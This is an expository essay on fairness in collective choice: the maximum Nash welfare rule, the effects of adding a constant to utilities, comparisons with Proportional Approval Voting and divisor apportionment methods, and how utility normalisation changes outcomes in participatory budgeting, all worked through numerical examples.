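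When there are more voters than issues, every outcome meets all of these standards for individuals. With m issues and n voters, a voter's proportional share is at most m/n times the value of her favourite option on the issue she cares about most. If m is no larger than n, winning that one issue would give her at least her share, so every outcome is proportional up to one issue. The other two shares are zero when m is smaller than n, because m/n rounds down to zero. In the example with 80 and 20 voters and five places, even choosing five X and no Y meets these standards. Fain and colleagues conclude that proportionality up to one issue suits three friends planning a year of films, but not thousands of residents choosing a handful of projects.

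### When every product is zero

If a group chooses at least as many items as it has voters, it can always avoid zeros by letting each voter name one item. If it chooses fewer, every feasible set may leave some voter with nothing. Every set's product of utilities is then zero, and *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (2020) points out that maximising the product no longer separates good outcomes from bad ones.

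Even in a large electorate, if one resident wants only a tram line that costs more than the whole budget, the product of utilities is zero for every affordable set. This case at least is easy to fix. No affordable set could help that resident, so we can leave them out of the product.

Conflicts between voters are harder to deal with. Fain and colleagues imagine that in the Durham ballot, where the city can pay for two of four projects, at least a few voters choose each possible pair. Whichever two projects the city funds, some voters wanted exactly the other two. All six pairs therefore have a product of utilities of zero, including the compromises that looked sensible.

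Even finding out whether a group has this problem can be hard. Garg and colleagues show that when k is smaller than n, no efficient algorithm can determine in general whether some choice of k items has a product above zero, unless P = NP. If each item is treated as the set of voters who approve it, the product can exceed zero only if some k of these sets together include every voter. Checking whether such sets exist is the set cover problem, which is known to be hard. For the same reason, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the largest product.

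### Serving the largest possible group

The usual repair has two steps. One first finds the largest number of voters who can all get something at once, and then maximises the product of utilities within such a group. (The other common repair adds a constant, often one, to every utility sum.)

Suppose 1,000 people vote in Durham. Of these, 510 want the school and the library, and 470 want the college and the museum. Among the rest, 8 want the school and the college, 6 the school and the museum, 4 the library and the college, and 2 the library and the museum. Funding the school and the library leaves 470 people with nothing. Funding the school and the college leaves only 2, the fewest possible, so the repair picks that pair.

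The repair also preserves proportionality up to one issue. Voters who care about n issues or fewer pass that test automatically, because winning their most valued issue would give them their share. A voter who cares about at least n issues is always in the group. If she had nothing, we could give her any of those issues that wasn't another voter's only source of utility. Each of the other n − 1 voters can rule out at most one issue, so at least one remains.

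The two steps don't always determine which group to serve, because several groups may tie for largest. *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2024) defines the rule to choose, among all outcomes that serve the most people, the one with the largest product of positive utilities. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (2026) uses the same definition. This causes no problem when all utilities are 0 or 1, but with finer utilities it can violate scale invariance.

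Suppose ten residents can have two new facilities. Eight of them want only a park, the ninth wants only a skate ramp, and the tenth wants only a chess table. At most nine residents can get something, either with the park and the ramp or with the park and the table. The park's supporters contribute the same factor to the product of utilities in both cases, so the choice depends on whether the ninth resident's number for the ramp is larger than the tenth's number for the table, although the two numbers have no common unit. If the ninth writes down 5 and the tenth writes down 10, the table wins. If the ninth then multiplies all her numbers by ten, the ramp wins.

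Conitzer and colleagues avoid this by fixing one largest group before comparing any products. Within that group, rescaling a person's utilities does not change which outcome has the highest product. The definition allows any largest group to be chosen, so the organisers could draw lots, as long as the choice does not depend on how large people's utilities are.

A more serious problem is that the repair maximizes the number of voters who get something before it considers anything else. Suppose that, in the earlier example with 80 X voters, 20 Y voters and five places, four of the Y voters instead each want a different item that nobody else values. There are now six kinds of wish and only five places, so every choice leaves someone out. At most 99 voters can get something, which requires choosing one X item, one Y item and three of the four individual items. Three of the five places then go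 to three voters, while the 80 X voters get one.

Choosing four X and one Y would serve 96 voters instead of 99, but it would give the eighty voters who want X 4 items each instead of 1. In the core with scaled utilities, the eighty have a claim to 4 items each, while the four voters with individual wishes, acting together, have a claim to only 0.04 of an item each. The repair leaves the eighty 3 items short of their claim to avoid much smaller shortfalls for other voters.

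### The price of avoiding zeros

The repair has this priority because the product itself does. With only one such voter, alongside 80 X voters and 19 Y voters, the product can be positive, so no repair is needed. It is largest with three X items, one Y item and the single voter's item. This gives one voter in a hundred a fifth of the places, and the X voters get three items instead of the four they could have had.

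*On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, 2024) gives a similar example for goods that each go to one owner. With ten people and ten goods, only one division gives everybody something, so the product selects it. One person gets a utility of 10 and the other nine get 1 each. A different division lowers one of the nine from 1 to 0 but raises seven of them to 9 and one to 10, which increases the total from 19 to 83.

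Fain and colleagues give an example of how far this can take the product from the core. In it, 20 voters together decide 10 issues, each with options A and B. Ten of the voters are specialists, each of whom cares about a different issue and values A on that issue at 1. The other ten are generalists, who all value B at 1 and A at 0.1 on every issue.

Choosing B on any issue leaves one specialist with nothing, so the product of utilities is positive only if A is chosen on all ten. Each specialist then gets 1, and each generalist also gets 1, from ten issues worth 0.1 each. Choosing B on every issue would have given each generalist 10. Since generalists are half of the electorate, they are entitled to half of that, or 5 each, but they get only 1.

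The table compares this outcome with two others. Its last column gives the smallest additive slack α at which no group has an objection when there is no multiplicative slack.

| Issues with option B | Utility of each generalist | Specialists with 1 | Specialists with 0 | Slack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |

The slack that A everywhere needs grows with the size of the example, and would be 49 with 100 issues and 200 voters. No fixed amount of slack is therefore enough to put the outcome that maximizes the product in the approximate core in every case. Yet A everywhere gives each individual voter at least twice their proportional share, which is 10/20, or 0.5, for a generalist and 1/20 for a specialist.

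Fain and colleagues think B everywhere is arguably fairer than A everywhere because it respects what half of the population wants, while the other half cannot agree on anything. This seems a little hard on the specialists, who are also half of the electorate. They have no common wish, but their wishes do not conflict, and A everywhere grants all ten. By the core's standard, choosing A on five issues and B on the other five does better than B everywhere, although somebody has to decide which five specialists lose.

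An egalitarian could still defend choosing A everywhere, because it gives the worst-off voter 1, while every other outcome gives somebody 0. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) associates the aim of maximising the smallest utility with John Rawls, and maximising the product achieves that aim in this example. The defence does not depend on the units, because zero stays zero however we rescale a voter's utilities.

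It is most convincing when the specialists' wishes are needs. Suppose each issue concerns a different public building, and each specialist uses a wheelchair and has business in only one of the buildings. A means installing a ramp, and B means spending the money on decoration, which the generalists prefer. Many people would choose ten ramps, even though the generalists get only a tenth of what they could have had. If the issues are ten film nights and each specialist has one favourite film, it is much less clear why the generalists should give up all ten evenings.

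But this defends the outcome more than the product. Suppose each specialist also gets 0.02 from option B on every issue. With A everywhere, all twenty voters still have 1, and the product is 1. With B everywhere, each specialist has 0.2 and each generalist has 10, so the product is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, the largest available. Maximizing the product now gives the generalists all ten issues, because the specialists report 0.02 for B instead of 0. Specialists who foresaw this would do better to report zeros. Leximin chooses A everywhere in both cases, so an egalitarian who wants to protect the specialists should use leximin.

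## What adding one to each utility sum does

The other common repair keeps every voter in the product and adds a constant to each utility sum, so that no factor can be zero. Fluschnik and colleagues, who study groups that choose items within a budget, call an affordable set c fair if it has the largest value of

(1 + u₁(c)) × (1 + u₂(c)) × ... × (1 + uₙ(c)),

or equivalently the largest value of ln(1 + u₁(c)) + ... + ln(1 + uₙ(c)). All utilities in their model are whole numbers.

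They explain in a footnote that adding one avoids what they call pathological situations, in which some voter's sum is zero. It keeps every logarithm finite, which brings the formula close to that of Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), a nineteenth-century rule for electing committees. They also cite Fain and colleagues to argue that it has better fairness properties when the voters' utilities have been rescaled to a common standard. The first reason is sound, but the fairness claim holds only for large groups of voters, and small groups are most at risk of getting nothing.

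Fluschnik and colleagues show the rule's fairness with an example that has groups of 300, 200 and 100 voters and three groups of one voter each. Every group has its own kind of item, which its members value at 1 and everybody else at 0. All items cost the same, and the budget pays for six. If a group of g voters has x items, one more adds g × ln((x + 2)/(x + 1)) to the sum of logarithms, which gives the following gains.

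| Group | First item | Second item | Third item | Fourth item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 voters | 207.9 | 121.6 | 86.3 | 66.9 |
| 200 voters | 138.6 | 81.1 | 57.5 | 44.6 |
| 100 voters | 69.3 | 40.5 | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| One voter | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The gains fall along each row, so the six largest numbers in the table give the best set. The three big groups get three, two and one items, in proportion to their sizes, and the single voters get nothing. Adding one helps here, because the plain product would give one item to each of the six groups, and half of the items would go to three people out of 603.

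However, the group of 100 only narrowly gets the last of the six places, with a gain of 69.3 compared with 66.9 for giving the largest group a fourth item. If four of the hundred moved away, their group would get nothing and the largest group would get four items.

### Very small and very large offsets

Nothing singles out the number one. Fain and colleagues replace it with a parameter, ℓ, and maximise

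ln(ℓ + u₁(c)) + ln(ℓ + u₂(c)) + ... + ln(ℓ + uₙ(c)).

This is smoothed Nash welfare with offset ℓ. When ℓ is zero, it is the plain product.

Suppose first that ℓ is positive but tiny. If a set c leaves z(c) voters with nothing, each of them contributes a factor of ℓ, and the smoothed product is

ℓ^z(c) × (the product of ℓ + uᵢ(c) over the voters who get something).

If a set d leaves more voters with nothing than c does, the smoothed product of d divided by that of c contains the factor ℓ^(z(d) − z(c)). This factor goes to zero as ℓ does, while the rest of the fraction approaches a fixed positive number, so c has the larger smoothed product when ℓ is small enough. If c and d leave equally many voters with nothing, the powers of ℓ cancel, and for small enough ℓ the set with the larger product of positive utility sums also has the larger smoothed product. There are finitely many feasible sets,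 so a single threshold for ℓ works for all comparisons.

Below that threshold, the rule first minimises the number of voters who get nothing and then maximises the product for the others. This matches the version of the previous section's repair that compares all outcomes serving the most people, so it has the same problem with the residents who wanted a park, a ramp and a chess table.

Baychkov, Lackner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Lower Quota*, study committee rules that work in stages like this. One of them, Adams-AV, extends John Quincy Adams's method for distributing seats. It first maximises the number of voters who have at least one approved item. Among the sets that achieve this, it counts a voter's second approved item as 1, the third as 1/2, the fourth as 1/3 and so on.

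An offset that looks small may still be far above the threshold. In the earlier example with 80 X voters, 19 Y voters and one voter who wants a different item, the single voter gets her item under the plain product. A positive offset ℓ gives the same result only if ln((1 + ℓ)/ℓ) exceeds the X voters' total loss from going from four items to three, which is about 80 × ln(4/3), or 23. So ℓ must be below about 10⁻¹⁰. In an electorate ten times as large with the same number of lone voters, it would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. An organiser who adds 0.01 to avoid zeros therefore loses the plain product's protection for lone voters, but may well prefer that in a large electorate.

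At the other extreme, we can write ln(ℓ + u) as ln ℓ + ln(1 + u/ℓ). The first term is the same for every set, so it has no effect on the choice. For large ℓ, the fraction u/ℓ is small, and ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2 for small x. Multiplying by ℓ leaves

u − u²/(2ℓ)

plus terms that are smaller still. As ℓ grows, the second term vanishes, and a set with a larger sum of utilities eventually beats any set with a smaller one. If two sets have equal sums, the second term decides between them in favour of the one with the smaller sum of squares, which is the more equal one. The rule thus approaches the largest sum of utilities, with a preference for equality that survives only as a tie-breaker.

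Between the extremes, a larger offset makes the rule more likely to leave people with nothing. In the earlier example with ten specialists and ten generalists, adding one is enough to reverse the outcome and give the generalists all ten issues.

### Two ways to read the added one

The usual zero for shared items is the outcome in which the group chooses nothing. Adding one moves that zero down by one unit, to an imaginary outcome that is worse for everybody than getting nothing. A voter who gets nothing therefore counts as having already gained one unit. If each item is worth one unit to her, her first item raises her factor from 1 to 2, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the logarithm of the product. Without the added one, this increase would be infinite. The increase from a fifth item changes much less, from 0.22 to 0.18.

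Lowering the zero by adding one does not suit Kaneko and Nakamura's theory better, even though they wanted an origin among the worst imaginable outcomes. Their origin was an actual outcome that people could compare with others. No one can describe an outcome one unit below nothing, and how bad it would be depends on what a unit means for each voter.

On the second reading, the zero point of the utility scale stays where it was and each voter starts with one unit. *Approximations for Allocating Indivisible Items with Concave-Additive Valuations* (2021), which studies a problem where each item goes to one owner, also treats the offset as an initial utility, equal to a fixed fraction of the value of the person's favourite item.

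When approved items are worth 1, it is as though each group already had one item of its own kind. Suppose G groups with separate tastes divide k items, and that items can be split. The groups then have k + G items between them, counting the imaginary ones, and the plain product divides these in proportion to the groups' sizes. A group of g voters out of n ends up with

(g/n) × (k + G) − 1

real items, provided that this is not negative for any group.

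With groups of 80 and 20 voters and five places, there are seven items to divide, counting one imaginary item for each group. The groups' shares are 5.6 and 1.4, or 4.6 and 0.4 real items without the imaginary ones. In the example with three large groups, if we ignore the single voters, there are nine items to divide, and the groups get 3.5, 2 and 0.5 real items. The last place was so close because the first and third groups' shares both end in a half.

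The imaginary item hurts small groups because every group gets one, regardless of its size. It uses up the whole claim of a group entitled to one item, but only a quarter of the claim of a group entitled to four. Groups of above-average size therefore get more than their proportional share, and the others get less.

### A fifth of the voters with nothing

With whole items, the 80 X voters take all five places. The sums of logarithms are

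80 × ln 6 = 143.3 for five X and no Y,

80 × ln 5 + 20 × ln 2 = 142.6 for four X and one Y.

The fifth X item adds 14.6 to the sum of logarithms, while the first Y item would add only 13.9, so the rule chooses five X items. This choice also gives the largest sum of utilities, but it violates justified representation, because the twenty Y voters are just enough to qualify for an item. With an offset below about 0.91, such as 0.9, the rule would choose four X items and one Y item.

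One could call this a near miss, because 21 Y voters out of 100 would have been enough for an item. But the gap widens when there are more places. Suppose a minority makes up a share p of the voters and everyone else wants the same k items. The minority gets nothing if its first item is worth less than the majority's last, which means that

p × ln 2 < (1 − p) × ln((k + 1)/k).

Multiplying the share p by k gives the number of places the minority is entitled to by its size. If that number is below the threshold set by the inequality, the minority gets nothing.

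| Places | A united minority gets nothing if entitled to fewer than |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.97 items |
| 5 | 1.04 items |
| 10 | 1.21 items |
| 20 | 1.32 items |
| 100 | 1.42 items |

For large k, ln((k + 1)/k) is close to 1/k, and the share p at the limit is small. The inequality then becomes pk × ln 2 < 1, so the limit approaches 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 items. For example, if 1,000 voters fill 100 places and 14 of them form a united minority, the minority is entitled to 1.4 places. Giving the minority one place would add 14 × ln 2, or about 9.7, but giving the other 986 voters their hundredth place adds 986 × ln(101/100), or about 9.8.

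### How PAV treats the same voters

Thorvald Thiele proposed PAV in 1895 for voters who approve some candidates and not others. A voter with j approved items in the chosen set adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/j to the set's score, and the set with the highest score wins. This sum, the j-th harmonic number, grows much like a logarithm. Fluschnik and colleagues conclude that when approved items are worth 1 and all costs are equal, PAV is "almost equivalent" to the product with one added to each utility sum.

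In the paper's own example, PAV and the product with one added both give the three large groups three, two and one items. With 80 and 20 voters, the two rules differ. The fifth X item adds 80/5, or 16, to the PAV score, while the first Y item adds 20, so PAV chooses four X and one Y. The product with one added chooses five X. If one of the twenty voters wants a different item instead, these two results stay the same, but the plain product chooses three X, one Y and that voter's item.

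To compare the rules in general, we can rescale the logarithm so that a voter's first item counts as 1 under both.

| Approved item | Value under ln(1 + u) | Value under PAV | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.585 | 0.500 | 1.17 |
| Third | 0.415 | 0.333 | 1.25 |
| Fifth | 0.263 | 0.200 | 1.32 |
| Tenth | 0.138 | 0.100 | 1.38 |
| Hundredth | 0.0144 | 0.0100 | 1.44 |

The ratio levels off at 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, as before. Multiplying all the values by a constant would not change which set wins, so the two rules nearly agree when all the voters being compared have many items. They disagree when some voters have many items and others have none, because a first item is then weighed against later ones, which count up to 1.44 times as much under the logarithm as under PAV.

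Subtracting ln(1 + j) from the harmonic number, without rescaling, also shows how the two rules differ. The difference is 0 for a voter with no items, 0.31 after one item, 0.40 after two and 0.45 after three, and it never exceeds 0.58. In effect, PAV maximizes the logarithm of the product with one added, plus a bonus for each voter, and more than half of the possible bonus comes with the voter's first item.

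Simulations by Baychkov and colleagues suggest how much the value of the first item can matter. They place two groups of 50 voters some distance apart, with 10 items near the first group and 90 near the second. Each voter approves the 10 nearest items, so the first group votes as a bloc and the second is divided. When the voters choose ten items, the divided group gets 3.5 of them on average under PAV. It gets 4.9 under a rule that counts successive items as 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, and 7.5 under Adams-AV, which puts a first item before everything else. The simulations did not include the logarithm with one added. That rule makes a first item worth only 1.71 times a second, compared with twice under PAV, so the divided group would probably do even worse than under PAV.

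### The rules as ways of distributing seats

When every voter supports exactly one group's items, choosing a set amounts to distributing seats among parties. Brill, Laslier and Skowron (2016), in *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods*, work out what rules of this kind do in such elections. Suppose a voter's first approved item counts w₁, the second w₂ and so on, with values that never increase. The rule then fills the seats one at a time. For each seat, it divides each party's number of voters by a divisor, which is 1/w₁ if the party has no seats yet, 1/w₂ if it has one, and so on, and gives the seat to the party with the largest result.

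PAV uses the divisors 1, 2, 3 and so on, which define the D'Hondt method used in more than 40 countries. Sainte-Laguë, another common method, uses 1, 3, 5 and so on, or equivalently 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, since only the ratios matter. Brill and colleagues note that D'Hondt slightly favours large parties compared with Sainte-Laguë. The divisors for ln(1 + u) are 1.44, 2.47, 3.48, 4.48, each close to 0.5 above D'Hondt's. Adding one therefore shifts the result towards large parties by about as much as switching from Sainte-Laguë to D'Hondt does.

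Brill and colleagues also prove that PAV is the only rule of this kind that always gives each party at least its proportional number of seats, rounded down. The reason is easiest to see when the proportional numbers are whole. A party with x seats then has x × n/k voters, so under PAV its last seat is worth n/k, whatever the party's size, and moving a seat to another party cannot raise the score. With ln(1 + u), the last seat is worth x × ln((x + 1)/x) × n/k. This is 0.69 × n/k for a party with one seat and 0.89 × n/k for a party with four, so a small party loses its seat first. *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (2019) credits Thiele with noticing that the harmonic numbers guarantee a proportional result among such parties.

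PAV and the product do agree in one sense. Suppose the same item can be chosen any number of times, as when voters elect parties and each party can fill any number of seats. Gölz and Yaghoubizade (2026), in *Approval-Based Apportionment*, describe a result by Peters that the shares of seats under PAV approach the shares that maximise the plain product as the number of seats grows.

The same should be true when one is added to each utility sum. If a voter's approved items fill a share v of k seats, then ln(1 + kv) equals ln k + ln(v + 1/k), so adding one to the utility amounts to adding 1/k to the share, which matters less as k grows. A group entitled to 1.4 seats out of 100 may still get none, but as k goes to infinity, this can happen only to groups whose share of the electorate shrinks to zero. The result for large k therefore offers little reassurance to people who want only one item,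 such as a playground.

### Which values protect a group entitled to one item

Suppose a rule of this kind counts a voter's first approved item as 1 and the j-th as wⱼ. Aziz and colleagues show that the rule satisfies justified representation for every set of ballots and every number of places if and only if wⱼ is at most 1/j for every j. PAV meets this condition because its wⱼ equals 1/j. Adding one to each utility sum makes w₂ 0.585, which is above the limit of 1/2, so that rule does not guarantee justified representation.

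To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose that at least n/k voters approve a common item but have no approved item in the winning set. Adding their item would raise the score by at least n/k. Each of the k chosen items contributes the amount by which the score would fall without it. A voter with j approved items in the set adds wⱼ to the contribution of each, for a total of at most j × 1/j = 1. Voters with none add nothing, so the contributions sum to at most n − n/k. At least one chosen item therefore contributes less than n/k, and replacing it with the common item would raise the score, which contradicts the assumption that the set won.

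To show that the condition is necessary, Aziz and colleagues take a j for which wⱼ is above 1/j and construct an election in which several equal groups get j items each and a smaller group, entitled to exactly one, gets none. For the product with one added, we can take j = 2 and eight places. Four groups have 14 voters each and a fifth has 8, for a total of 64, or 8 per place. A second item for a group of 14 adds 14 × ln(3/2), or 5.68, and a first item for the group of 8 adds 8 × ln 2, or 5.55. Each of the four larger groups therefore gets two items and the fifth gets none, even though no group is a majority.

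The rule can fail only when there are at least five places, the number in the example with 80 and 20 voters. With k places, a voter adds at most k × ln((k + 1)/k) to the contributions in total, because nobody can have more than k approved items. If a group of n/k voters has nothing, some chosen item contributes at most (k − 1) × ln((k + 1)/k) × n/k. For four places this is 0.67 × n/k, less than the 0.69 × n/k that the group's first item would add.

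The theorem also shows how far the offset has to come down. With a general offset,

wⱼ = ln((ℓ + j)/(ℓ + j − 1)) / ln((ℓ + 1)/ℓ).

For large j the numerator is close to 1/j, so the condition requires the denominator to be at least 1, which means ℓ can be at most 1/(e − 1), or about 0.58. At that offset the condition also holds for every smaller j (w₂ is 0.49, for example), and lowering the offset lowers all the values after the first. So with approval ballots, smoothed Nash welfare always satisfies justified representation if the offset is below 0.58, as when adding one half, but adding one doesn't guarantee this.

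### What a smaller offset cannot repair

A group large enough for several items can still get too few. Aziz and colleagues also define **extended justified representation**, which requires that if at least j × n/k voters approve j items in common, at least one of them gets j approved items. They prove that PAV is the only rule assigning fixed values to successive approved items that satisfies this condition, so no offset makes Nash welfare satisfy it.

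An offset of one half, the closest match to PAV among simple numbers, can give a group fewer items than it is entitled to. In one election, a group of 30 voters and fifteen groups of 14 voters choose 16 items. There are 240 voters, so one item corresponds to 15 of them, and the group of 30 is entitled to two. A second item for that group would add 30 × ln(5/3), or 15.3, to the sum of logarithms, but a first item for a group of 14 adds 14 × ln 3, or 15.4, so every group gets one item. Under PAV, the second item would add 15 and a first item for a group of 14 only 14, so the group of 30 would get two.

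We can use the contributions once more to see how large the shortfall can be when the offset is one. Suppose that a group of m voters agrees on an item outside the winning set and that none of its members has more than x approved items. Adding the item would raise the sum of logarithms by at least m × ln((x + 2)/(x + 1)). A voter with j approved items adds j × ln((j + 1)/j) to the contributions of the chosen items, which is always less than 1, so some chosen item contributes less than n/k. Since no replacement can improve on the winner, the group's entitlement, mk/n, must be below

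1/ln((x + 2)/(x + 1)).

This is 1.44 for a group whose members have nothing, 2.47 if they have at most one item, and 3.48 if at most two. The same argument for PAV gives 1, 2 and 3. Adding one therefore weakens the guarantee for a united group by about half an item, however large the group is. That matters little to a group entitled to twenty items, but it can decide whether a group entitled to one gets anything, since items can't be divided.

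Even PAV doesn't give every member of a group what the group is entitled to. According to Skowron's *Proportionality Degree of Multiwinner Rules* (2018), a united group entitled to j items gets at least j − 1 per member on average under PAV, and no rule can guarantee more. He also measures how much proportionality reduces total approvals. Values that fall more slowly than PAV's, such as 1/√j, guarantee a larger share of the greatest possible total but protect groups less well. Choosing five X over four X and one Y is a small example of the same trade-off.

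For approval ballots and items of equal cost, then, it is hard to see a reason to add one when PAV is available. The logarithm has the advantage that it works for any utilities, whereas Thiele's sum only makes sense for whole numbers of items. But the harmonic numbers extend to fractions too. Celine and colleagues, who study goods that each go to one owner, use the formula

H(x) = ∫₀¹ (1 − tˣ)/(1 − t) dt,

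which agrees with 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/x whenever x is a whole number and gives 0.61 for half an item. A group could score shared items in the same way and keep PAV's results whenever all utilities are 0 or 1. It would still have to agree on units. If a voter writes 10 instead of 1 for each approved item, her second item counts for 0.23 of her first under this formula and for 0.27 under ln(1 + u).

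## How to scale utilities before adding one

The plain product leads to the same choice whatever scale each voter uses, but the choice can depend on the scale once we add one to each utility. If a voter multiplies all her utilities by ten, her factor changes from 1 + u to 1 + 10u. This is a bigger relative change for some sets than for others, so a different set can have the largest product.

Suppose 100 voters choose three items. Eighty of them like only X items, ten like only Y items and ten like only Z items. Every voter gives the same score to each item they like and zero to the rest. The table shows how much each item adds to the sum of logarithms when that score is 1, 100 or 1,000.

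| Score | First X | Second X | Third X | First Y or first Z | Chosen items (X, Y, Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5 | 32.4 | 23.0 | 6.9 | 3, 0, 0 |
| 100 | 369.2 | 55.1 | 32.3 | 46.2 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 1,000 | 552.7 | 55.4 | 32.4 | 69.1 | 1, 1, 1 |

(With a score of 100, Y and Z tie for the third place.)

The voters want the same things in all three rows. If a liked item scores s, a voter with u liked items has the logarithm

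ln(1 + su) = ln s + ln(1/s + u),

and ln s is the same for every set. Scoring items at 100 and adding one is therefore the same as scoring them at 1 and adding 0.01. As the scores grow, the effective offset shrinks and the rule approaches the plain product, which gives each group one item because any other choice leaves somebody with nothing.

The outcome changes at scores of about 23 and 251. If voters give full marks to everything they like, marks out of 10 lead to three X items, and marks out of 100 lead to two X items and one other.

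Higher scores do not always make the outcome fairer. Here the groups are entitled by size to 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3 items, so giving them 3, 0 and 0 is closest to proportional, and PAV also chooses this. However, in the earlier example with 80 and 20 voters and five places, the minority gets the one item it is entitled to only if a liked item scores more than about 1.1.

### Scaling as a personal offset

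Normalisation is the usual remedy. Suppose we divide voter i's utilities by some number Dᵢ, such as the value of the voter's favourite item, and then add ℓ. The logarithm of the voter's factor is

ln(ℓ + uᵢ(c)/Dᵢ) = ln(ℓDᵢ + uᵢ(c)) − ln Dᵢ.

The last term is the same for every set c, so it doesn't affect the choice. Adding ℓDᵢ to each voter's raw utility sum, without scaling the scores, therefore gives the same result. Fain and colleagues note this for the case they use, in which Dᵢ is the voter's value for their favourite item, so scaling sets that value to 1.

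This restores scale invariance. If a voter multiplies all her scores by ten, Dᵢ also becomes ten times as large. Her personal offset grows with her scores, so her whole factor is ten times as large for every set. Any other Dᵢ that grows in proportion to the scores also restores scale invariance.

Three choices of Dᵢ are common, and one can also leave the scores as they are. Suppose a voter scores a pool at 10, a library at 6 and a park at 4, and the group can choose two of the three.

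| Set to 1 | Pool | Library | Park | Adding one is like adding this to the raw sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (raw scores) | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Favourite item | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Best feasible set | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 16 |
| All items together | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 20 |

One more raw point raises the logarithm of a voter's factor by about 1/(ℓDᵢ + uᵢ(c)). For a voter whose utility sum is already large, this is close to 1/uᵢ(c), and Dᵢ hardly matters. For a voter with zero utility, it is 1/(ℓDᵢ), which depends entirely on the scaling. The scaling therefore matters most for voters with zero utility, who are the reason for adding a constant.

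### Raw scores and the unit of money

Raw scores make sense when the numbers measure the same thing for everybody. In *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?*, Rosenfeld and Talmon (2021) asked students to imagine managing a shopping mall with a grant to spend, and showed them how much extra revenue each project would bring to each of five stores. A shekel of revenue is the same for every store, and rescaling would hide that one store has ten times as much to gain as another. Anyone adding one to these figures must still choose the unit, since the one could mean one shekel or one million shekels.

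Scores that express taste have no common unit. Approval ballots also leave the scale open. An approved item can count as 1, or it can count as its cost if we assume that voters get more from larger projects. Skowron (2026), in *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities*, treats both options as standard. *Participatory Budgeting* (2023) extends the cost option to scored ballots by multiplying each score by the item's cost.

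If utility is measured in money, the outcome depends on the unit the organisers use. Suppose every item in the election with 80, 10 and 10 voters costs 100,000 euros. In millions of euros, a liked item is worth 0.1, and the X voters get all three places. In thousands, it is worth 100, and they get two. In euros, it is worth 100,000, and each group gets one.

In a second experiment, Rosenfeld and Talmon gave 40 students approval ballots from an imaginary apartment building and asked which projects to fund. The students chose among sets of projects, each of which had the largest product of voters' utilities under a different way of calculating utility from the ballots. To avoid zeros, Rosenfeld and Talmon added 0.01 to each voter's utility instead of 1. If utility is the number of approved projects, 0.01 is a hundredth of a project. If utility is the cost of those projects in thousands of shekels,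 0.01 is 10 shekels, or 1/2,500 of a project that costs 25,000 shekels.

The students did not agree on how to measure utility. Their choices matched a measure based on the number of projects 38 per cent of the time, total cost 22 per cent and the square root of total cost 19 per cent. The group was small, but the result gives no reason to think that voters share one natural unit of utility.

### The favourite item

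If utilities are scaled so that each voter's favourite item is worth 1, adding one means treating each voter as if they already had an imaginary item worth as much as their favourite. This is easy to explain, and the imaginary item's value doesn't depend on the number of places. With approval ballots this scaling changes nothing, so the earlier comparison with PAV still applies, and an offset below 0.58 still guarantees justified representation when items cost the same. Fain and colleagues also use this scaling for their theorem about the core.

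The simplest way to get it is to ask for approvals. Rey and Maly report an experiment by Fairstein, Benadè and Gal in which 1,800 people recruited online used one of six ballot formats. Approving five projects did best on every measure, including speed and reported ease of use, though not by much. However, approvals don't let voters say how much more they like one approved item than another.

With scored ballots, the whole scale depends on a single item, which may cost too much to be chosen. Suppose the 20 Y voters in the election with five places also value a stadium ten times as much as a Y item, but the stadium costs more than the entire budget. Let the offset be one half. Without the stadium on the ballot, the first Y item adds 20 × ln 3, or 22.0, to the sum of logarithms, and the fifth X item adds 16.1, so the Y voters get one item. With the stadium on the ballot, a Y item is worth only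 0.1 to them and the first one adds 20 × ln 1.2, or 3.6, so the X voters get all five places.

Organisers can prevent this by ignoring items that belong to no feasible set when they look for each voter's favourite. The problem is harder to prevent if the stadium costs exactly the whole budget, because it is then feasible. Its twenty supporters have no hope of winning it against eighty people who want something else, but it still reduces the value of everything else the supporters like.

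### All items together

Another standard gives every voter a total utility of 1 to spread over all the items. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the reasons for it. The main reason is fairness, since each voter has one vote's worth of utility and so an equal say. Some ballots have this scaling built in, such as the cumulative ballots Rey and Maly describe, on which a voter's scores may add up to at most 1. *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores* (Eckart, Psomas and Verma, 2024) uses the same standard for items that each go to one owner.

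The trouble is that some people like more things than others. Suppose 100 voters, in two groups of 50, choose two items together. Voters in the first group like ten items equally, and those in the second like two other items equally. The last three columns of the table give the sum over all voters of the logarithm of one plus the voter's utility.

| Set to 1 | Value of a liked item (broad, narrow) | Two for the broad group | One each | Two for the narrow group |
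|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite item | 1, 1 | 54.9 | **69.3** | 54.9 |
| Best feasible set | 0.5, 0.5 | 34.7 | **40.5** | 34.7 |
| All items together | 0.1, 0.5 | 9.1 | 25.0 | **34.7** |

Two groups of the same size seem to deserve one item each, and two of the scalings give that result. Scaling each person's utilities to sum to 1 over all items instead gives both items to the group with narrow tastes.

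Some voters who like only two things may care more about each of them, but someone who enjoys ten films doesn't enjoy each of them a fifth as much as a friend who enjoys only two. Scaling every voter's utilities to the same total also makes the outcome depend on proposals that have no chance of winning. If the proposers withdrew eight of the ten items that the broad group likes, every liked item would be worth 0.5 and each group would get one. A neighbourhood that submitted its plan for a park in five slightly different versions would weaken its own supporters.

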